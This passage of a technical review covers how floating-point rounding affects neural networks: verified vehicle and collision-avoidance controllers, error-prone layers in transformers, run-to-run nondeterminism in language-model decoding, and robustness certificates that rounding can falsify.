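Teuber and colleagues applied the method to four networks. Two are for adaptive cruise control, which must keep a car from hitting the car in front or falling too far behind it. One outputs an acceleration and has more than 12,000 parameters. The other selects full braking, no acceleration or full acceleration. Both have 256 ReLU units. The other two networks belong to a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. One issues the next advice after "do not climb", and the other does so after "do not descend". Each has 270 ReLU units.

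The existing control envelope for the first cruise-control network was not robust, because it allowed the car to get so close that only braking at exactly full strength would prevent a crash. The researchers changed the envelope, proved that the new one was safe and robust, and then verified the network with an allowed error of 1.0 in its output.

When a network selects from a list of actions, even a tiny rounding error can change the selection near the boundary between two actions. No level of precision can rule this out, so the proof instead shows that every action the errors could lead to is permitted in that state.

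| Network | Verification in exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Time to choose the bits | Bits needed if all numbers have the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| After "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| After "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

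Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead. Verifying the first network took 4.6 times as long, but still under ten minutes. Choosing the bits took longer than verification in every case, but engineers have to do it only once per network. These times exclude the work people do to revise an envelope and prove it safe.

Using different lengths for different numbers saved only 2–6% of the bits and barely changed the running time. The first network needed 32 bits even to guarantee an error of at most 1.0. The true rounding error is probably far smaller, and most of the bits compensate for loose ranges and error bounds. The collision-avoidance networks needed 42 bits, but Aster's solver limits it to 32, so the researchers used Daisy, with extra steps to handle a network's matrices and loops.

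### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee applies to the plant model, and extends to the real machine only as far as the model describes it correctly. If a wet road makes the brakes weaker than in the model, the proof no longer applies. The cruise-control proof for the first network also allows for errors only in the output, and assumes that the network receives the true distance and speed. The method can include sensor errors, as in the robot example.

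Another limit is that the proofs cover only the two networks above, so they do not show that the whole warning system is safe. Earlier work had found that the full combination of collision-avoidance networks is unsafe even in exact arithmetic.

The verification tool must also handle its own rounding correctly, because rounding errors can invalidate a proof, just as they can invalidate a robustness certificate. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a tool with a mode that always rounds the ends of its ranges outwards, so that they contain the exact result. This mode works only on ordinary processors, and users can turn it off to save time.

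The input ranges must also be correct. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) uses rounding bounds from FPTaylor, a tool for floating-point programs, in a control design. The bounds are 0.146 for 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0000174 for 32-bit. As with RANUM's scan, they hold only for the ranges supplied, some of which came from simulations.

Other researchers use a similar approach for different kinds of error. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network replaces a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The original controller is designed to tolerate errors up to a fixed size, and a certified bound shows when the network's error stays within that limit. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) instead changes the network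 to keep its internal state away from values that could overflow.

### Larger networks

Controllers suit this method because their inputs are physical quantities with known meanings. For example, one of the standard safety properties for ACAS Xu limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Lemesle and colleagues point out that such a condition is much harder to write for images, because nobody has an exact definition of which pixel values show a pedestrian. Verification tools for image classifiers usually check only whether small changes to a given image alter its class.

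Network size is another obstacle. The complete proofs cover networks with fewer than 300 ReLU units. Aster can choose how many bits to use in a network with 44,545 parameters, but the standard compiler could not turn the resulting program into a chip design within five hours.

Closed software is another obstacle for large models. Netay (2025), in *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks*, presents a library that records how many bits of each value are still exact. It can follow every operation in matrix multiplication on ordinary processors because the source code is public. Nvidia's code for graphics processors is closed, and Netay argues that a guaranteed estimate there would require changing the algorithm or making it much slower.

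*TAO* (2025) bounds rounding errors in much larger models, including Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, more than 600,000 times as many as the cruise-control network has. *TAO* bounds the error of each operation separately and does not combine these bounds into one for the final output, because doing so is "impractical for deep models".

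## Locating the fragile layers of a transformer

Even without a useful bound on a whole model's error, engineers can try to find the layers that contribute most to the error and use higher precision in those layers. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) derives a risk score for each layer of a transformer and tests it on the smallest GPT-2 language model, which has 12 layers.

### How errors pass from layer to layer

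A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Each layer computes an update f(x) from the current vectors x and adds it to them, giving x + f(x). This addition is called the residual connection. The update comes from attention, which combines information from different tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Suppose a small error e reaches a layer. The residual connection passes it on unchanged, and the update adds a further error of at most ρ‖e‖, where ρ is the largest factor by which f can magnify a small change at that input. The error leaving the layer is therefore at most (1 + ρ)‖e‖, plus whatever rounding the layer adds. If the rounding added by layer i is at most uMᵢ, where u is the unit roundoff, then to a first approximation

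‖X̃ − X‖ / ‖X‖ ≤ u × Σᵢ (Mᵢ / ‖X‖) × (1 + ρᵢ₊₁) … (1 + ρ_L).

Here X is the exact output of the last layer, L, and X̃ is the computed one. Baek calls the left-hand side the mismatch. Each term of the sum is one layer's risk score, which is the error that layer adds multiplied by the most that all later layers can magnify it.

A layer's position can greatly affect how much its errors grow. If ρ is 0.5 in all 12 layers, later layers can magnify an error from the first layer by a factor of 1.5¹¹, or about 86, but an error from the last layer is not magnified. Baek describes residual connections as limiting the growth of errors with depth, but 1 + ρ is never less than 1, so the bound does not account for layers that shrink an error.

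### Errors in attention

Attention computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of those vectors' dimension. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

Baek's bound for attention has four terms:

- rounding in the dot products, which can be large when queries and keys are long vectors, even if the products nearly cancel and the score is small
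- rounding when the scores are scaled, which grows with the size of the scores
- rounding inside softmax
- rounding in the weighted sum of the values

The whole bound is proportional to the size of the values. The first two errors also pass through softmax, which is most sensitive when two tokens tie. An error of 0.01 in one score moves the weights by 0.25 percentage points if both tokens have a weight of 50%, but by only 0.01 points if the weights are 99% and 1%.

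### Errors in LayerNorm

GPT-2 normalises its vectors before attention and before the feed-forward network. This step, LayerNorm, replaces each entry x of a vector by

(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, and then applies trained scaling factors. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Baek's bound on the rounding error in this step is proportional to

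(ε + 2σ²) / (σ² + ε)^(3/2),

which falls as ε rises. For σ² = 10⁻⁴, raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ cuts this factor from about 182 to 33.

Much of the reduction occurs because the larger ε shrinks the output. An entry one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.95 with the smaller ε and 0.30 with the larger one. Relative to the size of the output, the factor is (ε + 2σ²)/(ε + σ²), which falls only from 1.91 to 1.09. This relative factor is always between 1 and 2, so no choice of ε can reduce the bound on the relative error by more than half.

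Changing ε also changes the function the network computes, so engineers would have to repeat their accuracy tests for a trained network with fixed weights. Computing the same step in higher precision would reduce the rounding error without changing the function.

### Ranking the layers of GPT-2

Calculating the risk scores exactly during a run would take too much computation, so Baek estimates them from values in the low-precision calculation. The estimates omit constants that depend on the hardware and software. They can be used to rank layers, but they give no upper limit on the error, and Baek states that they are not certificates of the mismatch.

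Baek first checked whether the sum of the scores predicts the mismatch between a 16-bit run and a float32 run. The test used 18 runs of 96 passages each, covering two number formats, three text lengths and three random seeds. The correlation was positive in all 18 runs and averaged 0.37. Leaving out the factors (1 + ρ) reduced the average to 0.21 and lowered the correlation in 17 of the 18 runs, which is good evidence that later layers affect how much an error matters. But a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in mismatch, so the sum is a poor guide to the error on any one passage.

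To test the ranking of layers, Baek next took the eight passages with the largest mismatch in each run, replaced one low-precision layer at a time with its float32 version, and measured how much the final mismatch fell. The table compares the resulting order with the order given by the risk scores. The last column shows the average result for a random ordering of 12 layers.

| Measure of agreement | Risk score | Random order |
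|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.362 | 0 |
| Pairs of layers in the right order | 64% | 50% |
| Most important layer identified | 26% | 8% |
| Overlap between the top three layers | 51% | 25% |
| Overlap between the top five layers | 62% | 42% |

The score is clearly better than chance, but it misses the most important layer about three times out of four. An engineer could use it to decide which layers to examine first, but not to rule out the rest.

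### Stabilising selected layers

Baek also used the scores to decide where to raise ε during training. The method, Bound-Guided Selective Stabilization (BGSS), picks layers with a high risk score, a large share of which comes from LayerNorm. It also requires ε to be already fairly large compared with the variance. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, 768uσ²/ε must be below 1. In float16, a layer with σ² = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵ gives 3.75, so BGSS would not raise ε there, however high the layer's risk score.

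The experiment trained GPT-2 in float32 for 256 steps and compared it with a float16 copy along the way. Baek tested BGSS against a random choice of layers and a rule that used only the total risk score. Each method could make 24 changes. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Method | Final mismatch | Largest mismatch during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.284 × 10⁻³ | 8.49 × 10⁻³ |
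| Total risk score only | 1.221 × 10⁻³ | 5.71 × 10⁻³ |
| BGSS | 1.243 × 10⁻³ | 3.14 × 10⁻³ |

The final mismatch hardly differed, though the rule based on total risk did slightly better than BGSS. The largest mismatch was lower under BGSS than under the total-risk rule for all three seeds. If the two methods were equally good, this result would still occur one time in eight, so three seeds are weak evidence. Baek calls the largest observed mismatch the worst case, but another text or a longer run could produce a larger one.

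Baek does not report how well the model predicted text after these changes. A lower mismatch means the float16 and float32 calculations agreed more closely, which could happen even if the larger ε worsened both sets of predictions.

### What a worst-case analysis singles out

In *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the relative error in every entry of a simplified transformer's output. Their transformer has one set of attention weights per layer, whereas GPT-2 has several. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a network with GPT-2's depth and layer widths, it allows an error of at least 60 times the correct value, even in double precision.

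In the experiments, small transformers with random weights usually had far smaller errors. The average error grew almost exponentially over 40 layers, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few very large errors dominated the average. Trained weights may behave differently.

The bound can still help identify operations that could produce large errors. If W_q and W_k are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score between tokens x and y is proportional to xᵀW_qᵀW_k y. The bound is larger when these matrices have large weights, or when their product stretches some directions much more than others. In the experiments, making the product larger increased the error, but the error grew more slowly than the bound. Budzinskiy and colleagues therefore recommend computing the scores and softmax in higher precision.

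They also find that LayerNorm can lose accuracy through cancellation when an entry is close to the mean. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It magnifies relative errors in the entries at most twofold. Baek's analysis gives less weight to the cancellation in LayerNorm because it measures the error of the whole vector, where a large relative error in one tiny entry makes little difference.

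### Which operations did most harm in a small GPT-2

The DistilGPT-2 experiments by Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro give a different order. The researchers reduced the precision of one part of this six-layer model at a time, while keeping the rest at float32 precision. With 6 significant bits and ordinary rounding, the model's perplexity rose from 62.5 to the following values:

| Part computed with 6 significant bits | Perplexity |
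|---|---|
| Output layer, which gives each possible next token a score | 519 |
| Feed-forward networks | 138 |
| Only the second matrix product in each feed-forward network | 80 |
| Attention, including softmax | about 75 |
| Only the dot products for scores and the weighted sums of values | at most 64 |

The attention scores, which the worst-case analysis singles out, were among the least sensitive parts. Even with 4 bits for the scores and weighted sums, perplexity rose only to 65.9. One likely reason is that each score is a sum of 64 products, whereas each entry of the second feed-forward matrix product is a sum of 3,072.

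The test of scores and weighted sums kept softmax at float32 precision, so it does not show that attention as a whole is safe in low precision. When the researchers reduced all of attention to 6 bits, the loss in prediction quality was about twice the sum of the losses from reducing its matrix products separately. The low-precision softmax may explain the difference, or errors in different parts may reinforce one another, which a ranking that tests each part on its own would miss.

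Errors can also reinforce one another across layers. Perplexity was 85 when only the first layer computed its second feed-forward product with 4 bits, but about 1,930 when all six layers did. With stochastic rounding, the corresponding perplexities were 83 and about 460.

Baek's ranking omits the output layer, which is the most sensitive part. Baek measures the mismatch in the vectors that enter this layer, so the measure leaves out any rounding error that arises in the layer itself.

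### Large errors that do little harm

A larger error in the final token scores can harm the model's predictions less than a smaller one. Stochastic rounding at 6 bits in the second feed-forward product caused typical random errors of 6.2 in these scores, compared with about 4.3 for the same rounding in the output layer. Yet the feed-forward errors raised the average prediction loss by only 0.05, while the output-layer errors raised it by 4.40.

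The explanation is that softmax ignores any change that is the same for every score. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro show that, for small errors Δ, the divergence between the original and the new probabilities is approximately

½ × (Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼΔⱼ)²),

where pⱼ is the original probability of token j. The expression in brackets is the variance of the errors, weighted by probability. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and their errors are 0.1 and −0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the divergence is about 0.005. Errors from the feed-forward networks mostly shifted all the scores together, whereas errors in the output layer changed their differences. Baek's mismatch measures only the size of the error, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

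These differences also affect the choice of rounding method. In one test, several parts of the model ran at lower precision together, and ordinary rounding throughout gave a perplexity of 96.1. Using stochastic rounding only for the final matrix products of attention and the feed-forward networks reduced this to 69.0 at the same precision. The best combination may differ for other texts and models.

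### Recomputing a few attention scores

The attention scores can look both dangerous in theory and harmless in experiments because only a few of them are sensitive. *LAMP* provides a test for finding these few. It first computes all the scores in low precision, then recomputes a score y in float32 if

2w(1 − w)|y| > τ,

where w is the token's attention weight and τ is a chosen threshold. For a score of 10, the left-hand side is 5 at a weight of 50%, but only 0.02 at a weight of 99.9% or 0.1%. The test therefore selects large scores whose weights are neither close to 0 nor close to 1.

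The researchers tried this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and measured how far its predicted probabilities diverged from those of a float32 run. Recomputing 0.3% of the scores reduced the divergence 12-fold, 1.6% reduced it 83-fold, and 7.6% reduced it 385-fold. In a separate comparison, recomputing a random 0.9% of the scores had no effect. Choosing the dot products with the most cancellation did not help either, although these have the largest relative errors. A search that examines each dot product in isolation would therefore pick the wrong ones.

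*LampAttention* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two newer model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and adapts it to FlashAttention, a standard way of computing attention in blocks to save memory. This version computes scores and exponentials in 8-bit formats, then recomputes selected blocks in 16-bit formats. Recomputing a minority of the blocks restored the models' normal performance.

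The experiments simulated the arithmetic because no commercially available chip adds up dot products natively in 8 bits. The method relies on a safety margin that the user sets by experiment, since worst-case bounds on the errors in the scores tend to be too pessimistic. It can save computation while preserving performance in tests, but it does not guarantee that every sensitive score receives the higher precision.

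## Rounding differences that change a language model's answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary and the program picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to the same models while changing the number and type of graphics processors (GPUs) and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). The wording and length of the answers changed, and some went from right to wrong.

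### How two tokens swap places

In one example, two bfloat16 runs produced identical text up to a certain token and then split. At that point, the leading tokens had these probabilities:

| Token | One run | Other run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

Under softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In one run, the score of "know" was therefore higher than that of "have" by ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. In the other run, the two scores were nearly equal. The difference between "have" and "need" was about 2.6 both times, so the change was in the score of "know". Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one score would explain the swap. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two texts can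 become increasingly different.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for a swap. If Δ is the change in a token's score between two runs, token v overtakes the leading token w when

Δ(v) − Δ(w) > score of w − score of v.

As in any classifier, rounding error doesn't change the model's choice if the top token's lead over the second is large enough. Du and colleagues ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 maths questions in both bfloat16 and float16, and 59 of the answers diverged. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was about the same whether or not the answers diverged, but the leads were very different. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16, while the median lead in the matched cases that agreed was about 5.9.

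Such swaps are rare for any one token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small model predict 32,640 tokens of existing text, first with each passage alone and then in batches of 32:

| Format | Change in the lead (99.9% of cases were below this) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.375 | 320 |
| float16 | 0.047 | 45 |
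| float32 | 0.000055 | 0 |

In bfloat16, about 1% of the predictions changed. If every token of an answer had an independent 1% chance of changing, 63% of answers would diverge within 100 tokens and nearly all within 1,000.

### Why the order of additions changes

Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of additions to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results, and the usual operations for generating text also give identical results when the batch stays the same.

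On a shared server, however, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. That would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The variation looks random to users because they can't see the other requests.

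Yuan and colleagues compared different settings instead of repeating the same one, so their results fit this explanation too. Splitting a model across more GPUs also divides its sums differently, and another type of GPU may do the arithmetic differently.

Tests can easily miss the effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with passages of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes they tried changed one model's leads. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of the leads, but a batch of 32 changed none. An engineer who tested only the 512-token passages would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

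### Accuracy and length in twelve settings

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The models attempted two sets of maths problems, AIME'24 and MATH500, and three sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model ran in 12 settings, one for every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

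The table gives the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and answer length (in tokens) across the 12 settings on AIME'24. The length figures are averages over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy: bfloat16 | float16 | float32 | Length: bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
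| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9 percentage points is about three problems. On the other four sets, which are larger, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was at most 2.3 points. Reasoning models varied most, probably because their answers are much longer and often contain near-ties.

Some variation remained in float32. According to the paper's appendix, the first model in the table gave differing answers to 99.6% of MATH500 problems in bfloat16, 86% in float16 and 5.8% in float32 (the main text gives 2.2% for float32). The two reasoning models still gave differing answers to 24% and 30% of the hardest programming problems in float32.

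Running everything in float32 takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each matrix to float32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of its MATH500 answers diverged. But it still does all its arithmetic in float32, so it does little to reduce the extra running time.

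For benchmarks, they also recommend sampling several answers at random and reporting the average. With 64 answers per AIME'24 problem, the first model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across settings of only 0.37 points in bfloat16 and 0.74 in float32. Random sampling probably accounts for more of this remaining variation than rounding does.

### Where the probabilities vary most

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the token probabilities behind the generated text. They ran four models in bfloat16 on four types of processor, one processor at a time. They ran each test question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and stopped comparing the runs at the first token that differed.

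Among the ten most probable tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but roughly 1% varied by 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and tiny near 0% and 100%. This pattern was similar across all the models and processors, and across versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the pattern comes from softmax. Softmax is most sensitive to score changes when the probability is near 50%, and the same is true when it computes attention weights. Changing one token's score by 0.125 moves its probability by about 3.1 percentage points at 50%, 1.1 points at 10% or 90%, and 0.12 points at 99%.

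These variations matter most when the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In greedy decoding, only the gap between the two highest scores matters. If the top token has a probability of 80%, that probability may vary noticeably, but the token's score is at least 1.39 higher than any other, so rounding is very unlikely to change the choice. If the two leading tokens are at 5% each, their probabilities vary much less, but rounding can still change which one ranks first.

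Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found less, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect on the typical size of the changes. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies varied different things. Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts at each batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues changed the accompanying questions on a single processor.

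### Fixing the order of additions

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size by rewriting the kernels, the GPU programs that carry out individual operations. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the only kinds of operation in a typical language model that add up many numbers. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower.

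Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens and often has to split that sum to run fast. Standard kernels choose the number of pieces according to how busy the processor is. For 1,000 tokens, they might use four pieces of 250. The new kernel instead fixes the size of each piece, so the split depends only on the length of the text. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232.

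To test the new kernels, Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The standard kernels produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard kernels and 42 seconds with the new ones, or 55 seconds before the attention kernel was improved.

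These kernels do not keep additions in a fixed order when they are spread across several GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, including members of Yuan's team, found that changing the number of GPUs could still change the results. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes newer kernels that keep results the same across several ways of dividing a model among GPUs.

Other methods act only on risky tokens. Du and colleagues recompute the final layer in float32 when the top two scores differ by less than 0.001, which happens for about 1% of tokens. For scores above 2, neighbouring numbers in both 16-bit formats are farther apart than that, so the test mostly finds exact ties. This selective recomputation raised the share of answers that were identical in bfloat16 and float16 from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above. Recomputing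 the final layer for every token took about 2.5 times as long and gave slightly lower agreement (60%).

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to produce larger leads. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

### Mismatched precision in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third affected the choice of tokens, and its history began with mismatched precision.

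In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token during greedy decoding. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler had converted some operations to float32 to save time, so operations that should have agreed on the top token did not. In a simplified example, one operation computes a highest probability of 0.501, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation uses the bfloat16 value of the same probability, it rounds 0.501 to 0.5 and discards the most probable token.

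The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a different fault. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The mismatch therefore did not directly cause the bad answers that August. Anthropic switched to an exact routine and moved more operations to float32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

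The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault was also hard to reproduce, since it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

### Repeatable answers and right answers

Higher precision can make a model's answers repeatable without making more of them correct. In float32, the first model in the table of AIME'24 results solved the same 13 of the 30 problems in every setting and failed the other 17. In bfloat16 on the A100 GPUs, it solved between 11 and 16, with an average of 14.

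Two different answers can also both be right, such as "Queens" and "New York City" for Feynman's birthplace. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that a model's bfloat16 and float16 programs were identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6%. On 100 maths questions, however, the same model got 9 right only in bfloat16 and 10 right only in float16. The format therefore decided the result on 19 questions, although overall accuracy was almost the same, at 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16.

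*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference on the grounds that variability is essential to how language models work. Repeatability is useful for finding faults and auditing past decisions, but a single fixed answer hides how close the alternatives were. An engineer can recover some of that information by recording the most likely token's lead over the runner-up at each step. A small lead warns that the answer may change, but the size of the lead doesn't show whether the answer is right, because a model can choose the same wrong token by a large lead every time.

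Choosing a token is a vulnerable operation even if every earlier step is accurate, because when two tokens nearly tie, even a tiny error can change which one is chosen. Finer arithmetic makes this rarer. Float16 rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16, and in the test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty it changed about a seventh as many predictions. But no number format can rule out a swap. The proof for the three-action cruise controller covers every choice the errors could cause. A similar proof for a language model would need a precise rule for which tokens are acceptable at each point in a text, and for most uses nobody has such a rule.

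## Robustness certificates that rounding can falsify

Nobody has an exact rule for classifying images either, so researchers often settle for a robustness certificate, which guarantees that the network gives the same classification to every input within a given distance of a particular image. Most certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found certificates that hold for the exact function but not for the running program, and developed a stricter check that accounts for rounding.

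### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proposed a certificate that takes almost no time to check. Suppose the top class leads a rival by some margin, and L is a Lipschitz constant for that margin. Moving the input by a distance ε then changes the margin by at most Lε, so the rival cannot catch up if

margin > L × ε.

If this holds for every rival, the image gets a certificate at radius ε. The distance between two images is the length of their vector difference. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 allows one pixel of a 28 × 28 image to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.011.

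A program needs to compute L only once per network, but in ordinary networks L is usually far too large to certify anything. Leino and colleagues therefore build the check into training. They give the network an extra output that scores highest whenever the check fails. This output is never the correct label, so training pushes the network towards a smaller L.

They also proved that if a classifier's labels for a finite set of points can all be certified using separate constants for each point's surroundings, some other classifier gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with one constant for all inputs. The proof does not show that training will find that classifier.

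A certificate guarantees only that the class stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 0.141, they certified the network's answers for 46.1% of the test images. Only 36.0% of the test images had answers that were both certified and correct, so more than a fifth of the certificates belonged to wrong answers.

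### Errors inside the certifier

A certificate can be false because the certifier computes L incorrectly. Tobler and colleagues found several ways to cause this in the program that Leino's team published. One used a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower end of float32's normal range. Rounding turned L into 0, so the program certified every output at every radius, even for an input exactly on the boundary between two classes.

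Another error came from a safeguard against division by zero, which added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before the program divided by it. When the length was much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the result shrank at each repetition and L came out too small. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST classifier in a way that barely affected its true Lipschitz constants. The program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified images, the researchers found another image within that radius that the network classified differently.

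The program's method of finding a matrix norm was also unsafe in principle, because it approached the norm from below. Stopping early could therefore make L too small. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above:

1. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its norm. For a 128 × 128 matrix, it is at most √128, or about 11.3, times the norm.
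2. Multiplying the transpose of a matrix by the matrix itself gives a new matrix whose norm is the square of the old one.
3. After k such multiplications, the certifier applies the estimate from step 1 and takes its 2ᵏ-th root. This also takes the 2ᵏ-th root of the overestimate, which after 11 multiplications is at most about 0.12%.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. This removed rounding from the certifier, but computing the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Their proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, a gap they left for future work.

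### False claims from a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding in the network can falsify a verifier's claims. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning one designed either to prove a classification robust or to produce an input that changes it. They dimmed test images until they only just passed as robust. They then used the verifier to find the input with the smallest margin in the permitted neighbourhood, and made tiny random changes to it. The margin there was almost zero, so rounding could determine the class.

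The test covered 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing a convolution on ordinary and graphics processors. Of the 320 cases, 82 yielded an image that contradicted the verifier. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. The permitted changes were large enough to matter in practice, at up to 0.1 per pixel for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

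Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they declare an image robust even if the smallest exact margin in its neighbourhood is barely above zero. CROWN, a verifier that uses cautious bounds instead, verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard still got a false guarantee from CROWN, but only for a network they had designed for that purpose.

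Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, because nothing guarantees that the extra radius will cover the rounding error. Someone who controls the weights can also make the errors larger by scaling up the scores.

### Rounding against a cautious bound

Lipschitz certificates are also conservative, because L bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere in the input space, and the margin usually changes more slowly around a particular image. Murray asked whether this is conservative enough to compensate for rounding in the network.

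A short calculation shows when it is. Suppose the margin near an image changes at a rate of at most k, which is less than L. If the image passes the check, the exact margin anywhere within the radius is at least (L − k)ε, apart from the rounding error in the margin measured at the image. A false certificate is therefore possible only if the rounding errors in the two margins add up to at least (L − k)ε, or in other words if

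ε ≤ total rounding error / (L − k).

For example, if L is 1, k is 0.5 and the total rounding error is 10⁻⁶, false certificates can occur only at radii up to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

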